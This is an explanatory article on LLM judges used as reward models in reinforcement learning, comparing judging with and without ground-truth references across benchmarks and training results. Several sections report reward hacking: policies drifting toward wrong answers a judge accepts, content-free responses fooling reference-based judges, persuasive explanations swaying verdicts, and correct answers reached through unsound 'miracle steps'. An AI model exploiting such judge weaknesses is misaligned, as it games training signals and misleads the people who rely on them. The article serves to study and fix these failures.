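# Generative reward models with and without ground-truth references in language-model reinforcement learning

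## How a judge's score trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behavior and making the high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and a separate program or model gives each answer a score, called the reward. An update to the policy's parameters then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

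For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward, such as by comparing a final number with the known result. Where no such program works well, developers can use a second language model, called a generative reward model or judge, to read an answer and write a verdict. The judge may see only the question and the answer, or the developer may also supply a correct answer to check against or another response to compare with. This choice changes which answers earn reward, and so what the model being trained learns to write.

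### One step of training

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each step begins with a prompt, such as a math problem. The policy, which is the model being trained, answers it several times, choosing words with some randomness so that the answers differ. A program or another model scores each response. The trainer then compares each score with the group's average to calculate an advantage, which is positive for responses above the average and negative for those below it. The update makes responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. The updated policy then generates the next group of responses, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

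The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 responses per question, though groups of 8 or 16 are common. The method depends on this repetition because it needs both successes to reinforce and failures to move away from. As Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail lacks one of the two.

Over many steps the policy moves toward a maximum of this objective:

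E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π writes to it, r is the reward, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_start, the model before reinforcement learning. Many papers call this starting model the "reference policy" or "reference model", which is unrelated to reference answers. A larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the starting model's spread of outputs, while a small β lets it concentrate on whatever scores highest. The DeepSeek researchers set β to 0.04. Some papers drop the KL term, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in its GRPO objective, and how far the policy drifts then depends only on the reward and the length of training.

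For a group of G responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of the response receives the same advantage. A solution that reaches the right answer through one bad step therefore has the bad step reinforced along with the rest, unless the reward source marks steps separately. A further device, clipping, limits how much a single update can change the probability of a token.

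The formula discards the overall level and scale of a judge's scores. Adding two points to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does doubling every score. If a judge on a ten-point scale gives seven responses a 7 and one response a 7.1, the 7.1 response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, the same as if it had scored 10 and the others 1. A slight preference, whatever its cause, can therefore count as much as a strong one if there are no other score differences in the group.

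Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick prove that the update from one prompt, leaving aside clipping and the divergence penalty, is a direction multiplied by a size. The direction points from the responses with reward 0 to those with reward 1. The size is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G responses have reward 1. It is zero when all the rewards are the same and largest when they split evenly. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which makes the size the square of the standard deviation. With one success in eight, the size is 66% of its even-split value under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. The division therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human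 Feedback* (2025) also notes.

Unanimous groups are common. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no signal. Some trainers discard such groups and sample more.

### Where the reward comes from

Most of the vocabulary comes from two older methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a scalar reward model learns from their choices. This model is a network, usually built from a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number and no text. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), which pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks correctness instead of using human preferences. A response earns a fixed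 reward if it agrees with a known answer or passes a test, and no reward otherwise. The check is typically done by a rule-based verifier, which is a program such as a symbolic mathematics checker or a set of unit tests.

A generative reward model can be used in either RLVR or RLHF. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues point out in *RLLM* that the verification function in RLVR may be a model that decides whether two expressions are equivalent. A judge that rates open-ended chat does the job of a scalar reward model in RLHF. Training on verdicts from an AI system instead of people is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Whitehouse and colleagues put their own method in this category. Their judge writes a reasoning trace and then a score, and only the score is used to train the policy.

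The written reasoning can still improve the score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives a grade-school problem in which two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. A model overlooked the word "each" and priced the pair at $8. A scalar-style verifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. A judge that worked through the steps in writing found that the pair should cost $16 and scored the solution 0.0015. One example is little evidence of how the two methods compare on average, but it shows that written reasoning can catch an error that a scalar-style verifier misses.

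*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which introduced the judge DeepSeek-GRM, reports that generative reward models are much less computationally efficient than scalar ones of the same size. It also reports that DeepSeek-GRM lagged behind scalar models on verifiable tasks, and that giving it a reference narrowed this gap.

Developers have several ways of turning a written verdict into a number. Zhang and colleagues ask the judge whether the answer is correct, take the probability that its next word is "Yes", and average that probability over 32 separately sampled chains of reasoning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also bases its reward on the verifier's confidence. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, one judge writes an integer from 1 to 10, and the software assigns a 5 if it cannot find a valid number after three attempts. Another judge ranks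 four responses, which then receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so even equally good responses get different rewards.

### With a reference and without

A judge without a reference computes r(x, y), and a judge with one computes r(x, y_ref, y). *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reference-based reward systems, makes the same distinction. However, y_ref can stand for two quite different things.

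The judge may be given a ground-truth reference, an answer taken to be correct. It then decides whether the response agrees with the reference, and a response can do no better than match it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using a model in this way for questions with free-form answers, while keeping rule-based checks for mathematics and code where rules could verify the answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes prompting an existing model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score responses against a reference answer, because purely rule-based rewards can reject correct responses that depart from the expected format. A judge with a ground-truth reference may also have to assess more than whether the answers match. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge receives the reference as additional context but is still instructed to evaluate the whole response.

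y_ref can instead be a comparison reference, a good response that isn't assumed to be the only right one, so the response being judged can be better or worse than it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes using both kinds of reference. For questions with a known answer, a judge graded agreement on a five-step scale. For open-ended questions, the judge returned −1, 0 or 1 if the response was worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that estimates how likely a response is to win against a fixed reference, with a deduction for excessive length. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar prompt, in which the policy's response is labeled A, a high-quality reference is labeled B, and the judge picks the better one.

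A reference-free judge reads only the prompt and the response or responses it scores, but it can still make comparisons. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), the judge is prompted to pick the better of two responses on grounds such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Whitehouse and colleagues compare the policy's own responses with each other. Judging every pair in both orders takes 56 verdicts for a group of eight. They also use a method that takes 14, in which they pick one response at random as a pivot and compare the other seven with it, again in both orders. They call the pivot a "reference", but it is an ordinary sample that receives its own reward, and its quality has not been verified. In *GRAM* (2025), "reference response" means the other member of a pair.

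Judges called "GenRM" differ in what they read. MiniMax's developers use the name for a judge that checks agreement with ground truth, and Step 3.5 Flash's developers use it for one that compares responses with a fixed reference. The judge that Zhang and colleagues called GenRM in 2024 reads only a problem and a candidate solution. They showed a reference solution to another model, which wrote example verifications for the judge to learn from, but left it out when training the judge so that training would match later use. They used the judge's scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, not to train a policy. With a judge built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this raised the share of GSM8K grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The result doesn't show how well the judge would work as a reward, where the policy changes in response to the judge's mistakes.

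### When the judge is wrong

Two rates describe the errors of a judge that accepts or rejects responses. The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. Overall accuracy combines them, so it can mislead when most responses are of one kind. The harder part of VerifyBench contains 291 correct and 709 wrong responses, so a judge that rejected everything would be 70.9% accurate. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a capable general model, reached only 54.7%, although Yan and colleagues had chosen the cases partly based on that model's disagreements with four others. The judge that rejected everything would still be useless for training, because it would give every response in a group the same score.

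In this example, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and two of them are correct. The table shows the resulting advantages under four judges, where an accepted response gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0.

| Responses the judge accepts | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct ones | 100% | 0% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
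| One of the correct ones | 50% | 0% | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Both correct ones and four wrong ones | 100% | 67% | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All eight | 100% | 100% | 0 | none rejected |

With the accurate judge, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. With the strict judge in the second row, the update slightly lowers the probability of one correct response and greatly raises the probability of the other.

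The lenient judge in the third row accepts six of the eight responses. Each of the six gets +0.58, so the update reinforces each of the four wrong answers among them as strongly as each of the two right ones. The other two wrong answers get −1.73, three times the penalty they would have received from the accurate judge, so whatever distinguishes them has the most influence on the update. If they broke off in mid-sentence, the policy would mostly learn to finish its sentences. The update still carries some useful signal, because the correct responses together receive +1.15 and the wrong ones −1.15. With the accurate judge, the totals were +3.46 and −3.46. The totals are smaller here because the gap between the judge's two rates is narrower.

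The training arithmetic does not expose the mistake. Two accepted out of eight and six accepted out of eight have the same standard deviation, so the multiplier in Bay and Yearick's formula is the same for both judges, and only the direction of the update differs. Dropping the division by the standard deviation does not help, since the six accepted responses would still each get +0.25. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that the algorithms it surveys treat the reward as fully reliable, and notes that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps.

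If the judge keeps accepting a kind of wrong answer, the policy writes it more often, and the average reward rises while correctness does not. This rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in the quality it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. The ordinary training update is enough to produce it, without any intent by the policy. The judge's error rates measured before training may not hold for long, because the policy's responses drift toward those the judge wrongly accepts.

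A policy's quality can fall while it trains on a judge's scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy with 4 billion parameters learned from a judge of the same size that had been trained for judging and reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy's "gold" Elo rating, a chess-style rating that stands in for true quality, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy that learned from an untrained version of the judge was rated 542. A trained judge that answered without reasoning produced a better policy, which peaked at 961 and stayed ahead of the policy from that judge's untrained version throughout the steps compared. A fall in the gold rating does not by itself prove reward hacking, since training can go wrong for other reasons. But a further comparison, using judges saved at intermediate points of their own training, found that the most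 accurate judge on a fixed test did not necessarily produce the strongest policy.

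## Judging a response against a ground-truth answer

A judge finds the response's final answer and checks whether it is equivalent to the ground-truth reference. It returns either a yes-or-no verdict or the probability it assigns to "yes".

Developers often simplify the first step by showing the judge very little of the response. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su and colleagues) gives the judge only the last non-empty line, along with the question and the reference. The prompt instructs the judge to check whether the final output matches the reference exactly, and to answer NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A correct response that ends with a polite remark on a separate line could receive no reward. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a similar judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which receives the question, the true answer and the predicted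 answer. Its developers withheld the policy's reasoning to avoid biasing the judge. This prevents a persuasive but mistaken derivation from swaying the verdict, but the judge also can't detect a bad derivation behind a correct answer.

### Why comparing is easier than solving

Suppose the question asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ⋯ + 99 − 100. A judge without a reference has to work out that the terms form fifty pairs, each equal to −1, or check the response's derivation for mistakes. A judge given the answer, −50, only has to check whether the response ends in −50. Judging without a reference gets harder as the mathematics does, while the difficulty of comparing a response with a reference depends mostly on how complicated the answer looks.

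*Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports how well one small model, Qwen3-4B, solves problems and how well it judges answers against references. On PrincipiaBench, a set of advanced problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects, the model solved 27% without extended reasoning and 41% with it. When it judged other models' answers to problems from the same set against the references, it agreed with human annotators in 92.26% of 168 difficult cases. A judge that always answered "not equivalent" would have agreed in 55% of those cases, so the solving and judging percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is still large.

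VerifyBench is a more direct test because it runs the same judges with and without the reference. Yan and colleagues collected reasoning questions from 41 sources and sorted them by answer type: number, expression, multiple choice, or text. They had 22 models write responses. At least two people labeled each retained response, and another annotator settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, so random guessing would be right half the time.

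| Judge | Accuracy with the reference | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 78.90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.00% | 75.75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 74.40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.25% | 75.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 62.10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.95% | 55.35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 44.15% | 44.50% |

Qwen3-4B with the reference was 13 points more accurate than Qwen3-32B without it, although Qwen3-32B is eight times as large. The reference helps only if the judge can compare the response with it. It did not help the smallest Llama model, which scored below chance either way.

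*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports the same contrast in the grading of finished models. Language models that graded without reference answers agreed poorly with human graders, and the paper recommends matching free-form answers to a reference instead.

### When two answers count as the same

A rule-based checker can miss a correct answer that is written differently from the reference. In one case from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, the reference was −4ni and the model wrote −4in, with the letter i typeset differently. In another, the reference and the response gave the same infinite product, but one used n as the index and the other used m, and the reference began with the words "The generating function is". A mathematician would accept both responses at a glance, but SymPy, the library on which the checker math-verify relies,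 did not recognize either pair as equal.

Language models also make mistakes when they compare a response with a reference answer. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a correct expression because it was unsimplified and looked different from the reference. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of VerifyBench's numerical answers correctly but only 78.1% of its equations.

Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. The first is wrong if the problem asks for an exact value, but acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded one. The judge therefore needs the question as well as the two answers, and often a convention for what counts as equivalent. Under a grading prompt for science-olympiad problems, reproduced in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), for example,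 6.69 counts as equal to 6.7, and the judge should accept equivalent names for a compound and allow for differences of unit.

A response may also be more specific than the reference. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave its human annotators a rule for this. If the reference is "December 20", then "December" is wrong because it is incomplete, while "December 20, in Paris" is right unless the added information is false or contradicts the rest of the answer. The rule is sensible, but the reference contains nothing about Paris, so the judge has to check that part from its own knowledge, as it would without a reference.

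Questions with several right answers cause two problems. If a question asks for all the solutions of an equation, their order usually doesn't matter, but Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected correct lists ordered differently from the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 87.1% on answers with multiple values. If a question asks for any one of several acceptable answers, the reference is incomplete. For example, a policy asked to name a prime between 20 and 30 might write 29 when the reference is 23. A judge that follows the reference strictly will reject 29, and accepting it requires the judge to solve the problem itself.

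Developers can reduce this second problem by listing every acceptable answer. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges*, a response is correct if it matches any one of several references. Developers can also leave out questions with this problem. VerifyBench excludes proofs and open-ended prompts, so its accuracies measure how well judges do on questions suited to checking against a reference.

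### Rule-based checkers and language models

A rule-based answer checker performs the same steps with fixed code. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form, and compares it with the reference using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. The code takes little compute, and a developer can read it to find out why it rejected an answer, but it handles poorly any answer in a form its developers did not foresee. On VerifyBench, math-verify correctly judged 85.6% of numerical answers but only 51.6% of textual ones, which is hardly better than chance.

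*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares math-verify with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on more complicated answers. The comparison used a sample of 200 pairs of answers on which the two verifiers disagreed. Math-verify had accepted the response and o3 had rejected it in 100 pairs, and the verdicts were reversed in the other 100. Two people examined each pair, and the 168 on which they agreed form a set called Principia VerifyBench. o3 was right on 94.05% of the pairs in this set.

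Since exactly one of the two verifiers was right in each case, math-verify's accuracy was the remaining 5.95%. This figure doesn't measure its accuracy in ordinary use, because the set excludes all the pairs on which the verifiers agreed. Math-verify both accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted 93 of the 168 responses, only five of which the annotators considered equivalent to the reference. A symbolic checker that misreads a complicated expression can therefore reward a wrong answer or reject a right one.

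Other language models also did well on the set, including GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which agreed with the annotators in 95.24% of cases. Training a model specifically for verification did not guarantee better results. CompassVerifier-3B, a small model built for this purpose, rejected about a third of the equivalent answers.

On simpler answers, however, a rule-based checker can make fewer errors than a language model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports the errors of both kinds of verifier on 500 responses to MATH500, a set of competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the equal fraction 448/15625. The language model rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 wrong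 ones. Since at least 81 of the 500 responses were correct, at most 419 were wrong, so its false-positive rate was at least 40%. In one response it accepted, the sum from the question was miscopied and the box for the final answer was empty.

These results are compatible. MATH500 answers are mostly short and easy for a program to parse, while the Principia researchers deliberately chose answers that are not. They also used a much stronger language model as the judge than many developers can afford to run on every training response. Which checker is better depends on the form of the answers and on which language model does the judging.

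Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches. They ran a judge on 5,000 labeled examples, grouped its recurring mistakes, and described each pattern with examples and counterexamples. If code could reliably settle a pattern, they turned its description into a small program that returns "correct", "incorrect" or no decision. They added a program to the system only if it caused no new errors on the 5,000 examples. For patterns that needed judgment, they added guidance to the judge's prompt. The system runs the programs on each answer first, and a language model judges any they leave undecided.

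The resulting accuracies, in percent, are among the more recent for reference-based verifiers:

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of text | 50.55 | 70.76 | 46.68 | 61.52 |
| math-verify | 66.95 | 76.00 | 60.32 | 59.92 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55 | 87.90 | 86.24 | 90.80 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, benchmark's own prompt | 96.30 | 90.29 | 86.76 | 90.77 |
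| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier | 96.75 | 92.43 | 89.92 | 93.11 |

AutoVerifier's programs also cut the number of calls to the language model by 32%. The paper claims a large margin over earlier verifiers, but its results table does not fully support this. CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, a small model that can run calculations while it judges, scores within 0.6 points of AutoVerifier on all three benchmarks where both have scores.

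The second column shows VerifyBench-Hard, the harder part of VerifyBench, where most responses are wrong. Exact matching scores 70.76% there by rejecting nearly everything. Yan and colleagues started with about 1.45 million responses from 18 models, selected cases on which five strong judges had split three to two, and had people label them. This selection lowers the scores of those five judges in particular. One of them, Qwen3-32B, scored 95.8% on the ordinary set but 71.8% on the hard one. Later evaluations still use these items, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 316 of them in its benchmark.

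Accuracy is lower on some tasks with less clear-cut answers. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B compared responses about very long documents with a ground-truth answer and returned 1 or 0. It agreed with human annotators in 88% of summarization cases and 82% of classification cases, and three other kinds of task fell in between. Each figure comes from 50 examples, too few to rank the tasks, but all five are below the same model's 92% on VerifyBench.

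### Training a small judge for many subjects

A large judge takes a lot of compute because it has to evaluate every response the policy generates during training. Su and colleagues first tried two off-the-shelf models from the same family as judges. A policy trained with rewards from the 72-billion-parameter judge reached 62.7% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 58.8% for one trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge. They then trained the smaller model to reproduce the larger one's judgments.

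They used two collections of Chinese exam questions, translated into English. One contains school mathematics questions with reference answers that average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in common mathematics benchmarks. The other, ExamQA, covers at least 48 college subjects, including medicine, law and economics. Its questions were originally multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write an answer. They estimated that 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions have single-term numerical answers that a rule could check.

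To collect examples for the smaller judge, the researchers took 20,000 questions from each collection and trained a policy on them with the 72B model as judge. The policy wrote four responses per question, which gave 160,000 combinations of question, reference, response and verdict. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the verdicts. Because the policy improved during this training, the examples included both weak and strong responses, with the formatting faults that occur in real training. The researchers excluded these 40,000 questions from the later experiments.

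The judge can supply a binary reward or a soft one. For the binary reward, the software takes the judge's verdict as 1 or 0. For the soft reward, it takes the probability that the judge assigns to "yes":

r(x, a, y) = P("yes" | x, a, last line of y)

where x is the question, a the reference answer and y the response. If the judge says yes with probability 0.9, the response earns 0.9, and if it says no with probability 0.9, the response earns 0.1. Two responses that would both have earned 1 can thus receive different rewards when the judge is surer of one of them.

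That difference is useful only if the judge's confidence tracks correctness. GRPO discards the scale of the scores within a group, so a gap of 0.02 between correct responses, perhaps due to wording alone, can count as much as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. Su and colleagues scaled rewards across the whole batch instead of within one question's group. A batch normally includes many clear rejections, so a gap of 0.02 has much less effect.

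They compared the rewards using three training algorithms, REINFORCE, REINFORCE++ and RLOO, which, like GRPO, reinforce responses with above-average rewards. Every run started from Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 43.4% of the mathematics questions and 15.0% of the multi-subject ones. Each cell in the table gives the trained policy's accuracy in percent, first for mathematics and then for the multi-subject questions.

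| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rule, binary | 57.2 / 24.2 | 56.5 / 25.0 | 58.5 / 26.3 |
| Text rule, soft | 41.7 / 20.3 | 46.2 / 21.4 | 44.6 / 16.6 |
| 7B judge, binary | 62.5 / 27.3 | 62.0 / 29.1 | 63.0 / 28.1 |
| 7B judge, soft | 62.2 / 31.2 | 61.3 / 29.0 | 62.9 / 30.0 |

The judge's soft rewards made little difference in mathematics. On the multi-subject questions, they improved scores by 3.9 points with REINFORCE and 1.9 with RLOO, but did not help with REINFORCE++. Results with the 72B judge were similarly mixed, and with REINFORCE++ its soft rewards scored 1.5 points lower than its binary ones. The researchers suggest that the judge's confidence is more informative where answers vary in wording and matches are less certain. The results fit that explanation, but the benefit also depends on the algorithm.

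The 7B judge beat the text rules in every comparison, and its lead over the binary rule grew with more data. With 100,000 training questions, RLOO and binary rewards, the policy trained with the judge scored 65.0% in mathematics and 35.0% on the multi-subject questions. The policy trained with the rule scored 51.7% and 16.9%, lower than with 20,000 questions. On two other datasets, NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct, the judge's lead was about ten points.

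However, these rules were much cruder than math-verify. The binary rule checked whether the reference text appeared in the response, and the soft rule measured the overlap between their words. With references dozens of words long, a correct paraphrase would fail the binary rule and score poorly on the soft one. The experiment shows that a language model is better than text matching for long answers, but not how it would compare with a well-designed symbolic checker on short ones.

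A further weakness is that the 7B judge was trained using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also graded the final results. A policy that learned to produce answers the larger model wrongly favored would therefore have scored well on the test too. Su and colleagues compared the grader with GPT-4o and found strong agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 on the other subjects. This makes errors peculiar to one model less of a concern, but two language models can share a mistake that a human expert would catch.

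### Accepting answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges given a reference answer sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, even though such responses should fail the comparison. A policy that happens to produce one of these accepted responses during training earns full reward without attempting the question.

To address the problem, the researchers added 20,000 worthless responses, labeled as wrong, to the 160,000 training examples from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They fine-tuned judges of 7 and 32 billion parameters, called Master-RMs, on the combined set. They left the test inputs out of the added examples so that the judges could not memorize them. Across five benchmarks, the Master-RMs accepted the test inputs at a rate of zero or close to it.

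The repair evidently generalized beyond the exact training examples. But the researchers tested the new judges only on a fixed list of inputs they had already identified, and a policy in training may find others that these judges would accept.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A judge that compares only final answers can make every comparison correctly and still reward a solution with flawed reasoning. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the developer wants the reward to measure. *Checking the Checkers* notes that if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

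Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined solutions in which Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with final-answer rewards, reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The most common fault was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 (34 instances). In 22 instances, an invalid method gave the right number by coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. The model also generalized from a few cases, assumed convenient facts, such as that a triangle was equilateral, or made errors that happened not to affect the result.

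The remaining 21 instances were "miracle steps", in which the correct result appears after reasoning that does not lead to it. In one instance, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote the correct pair without deriving it, checked it only for n = 1, and declared it the unique solution.

To find out where these answers came from, Mang and colleagues had the model give a final answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of flawed solution. The researchers consider memorization from earlier training a likely contributor. The experiment can't establish this, because a model may also be able to roughly guess the answer to a problem it hasn't seen. But it does show that the model often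 had access to the result without deriving it. A final-answer reward reinforces a solution that skips to the correct result as strongly as one that proves it.

Stronger models make these mistakes too. The researchers tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions where every correct answer from their baseline model had relied on bad reasoning. GPT-5 used unsound reasoning behind the right answer in 4 of 29 solutions, and o4-mini did so in 12 of 25. They chose the questions to provoke the problem, so the usual rates are probably lower.

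Multiple-choice questions make it even easier for a model to answer correctly without sound reasoning, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Gazal-R1* (2025) used only multiple-choice questions in the GRPO training of its medical model, and acknowledges that the model could learn to pick the correct letter without mastering the clinical reasoning.

One remedy is to have the judge read the whole solution. Mang and colleagues gave their judge a rubric for assessing the reasoning on each problem and used its graded score as the reward. They measured the share of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer through sound reasoning. This share was 26.7% after training on final answers alone and 62.6% after training with the rubric judge. Miracle steps fell by 71%. The share of problems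 with at least one correct final answer, regardless of reasoning, also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%, as implied by the reported gaps between the two measures. Penalizing unsound solutions therefore did not reduce the share of problems the policy answered correctly, at least when it had many attempts.

The ground-truth answer is still useful to such a judge. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to write rubrics. GPT-5 solves each problem several times, a check against the reference separates the correct attempts from the flawed ones, and GPT-5 then lists what distinguishes the two groups. The paper also notes that rubric scores can reward visible effort, such as self-correction and repeated checking, so a policy can raise its score by displaying more of it without improving the answer.

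Judges that read more text have more opportunities to be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzed 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly credited a response with meeting a rubric item. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made nearly the same kinds of mistake. For example, both accepted a related concept in place of the required one and credited claims when the supporting argument was missing. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides 2,458 human-labeled cases for measuring such errors on longer work, including coding-agent records that average 49,400 tokens.

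In formal logic, a developer can check the argument separately from the answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a policy that must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and submit a proof if it answers true or false. If the policy correctly answers "true" but its proof fails, the line of argument for "true" earns 1 for the correct judgment, 0 for the proof and 0 for consistency between them. The policy therefore gets some credit for the correct answer, but less than it would with a valid proof.

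## Judging a response without a reference

A judge without a reference must work out for itself whether a response is right. It can assess one response at a time, either by scoring it or by accepting or rejecting it. *No Free Labels* (2025) calls this single grading. It can also choose the better of two responses (pairwise grading) or rank several.

When every response in a group is wrong, an accurate accept-or-reject judge rejects them all and produces no update, but a judge that ranks the responses still puts a wrong answer first, which reinforces it.

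*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings of the same response varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale. Because GRPO ignores how widely the scores are spread, small chance differences among clustered ratings can steer the update. Most responses look good in isolation, so showing the judge two together can reduce the clustering.

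Researchers can test a judge's reference-free verdicts most directly on questions with one correct answer. They hide the answer from the judge, then use it to count the judge's mistakes. They can't do this for most open-ended tasks.

### Knowledge and appearance

Suppose a response says that a train covering 150 km in 2.5 hours averages 65 km/h. The judge can divide 150 by 2.5, get 60 and reject the response. If it checks only that the response uses the right formula and units and gives a realistic speed for a train, it will miss the error. The judge therefore has to be able to do the calculation itself.

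*No Free Labels* compared language models' verdicts with financial professionals' grades on 1,200 responses to finance questions and other difficult prompts. Without a correct reference, the models agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the models could answer correctly themselves. References written by experts largely solved this problem. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) also tested how much its judges knew about the task and how a reference changed their verdicts, in three languages.

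Source documents can also supply knowledge that a judge lacks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good items and on bad ones, so guessing scores 0.5. In one comparison, the worst judge with the source document scored 0.775, while the best judge without it scored 0.587.

Other experiments keep the answer the same and change the text around it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares the verdicts of 14 judges on wrong answers with and without an explanation. A plain justification lowered the rate at which they rejected these answers by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberate persuasion lowered it by 12.5. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer in 36–39% of cases, compared with 10% for added text that offered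 no support for the answer. The effect averaged about 20 points for open-source judges and was smaller for most proprietary ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often with an explanation than without one.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports a similar effect with Qwen3-8B on factual questions. The model accepted more answers after reading the reasoning behind them, mainly because it accepted wrong answers that it had first rejected.

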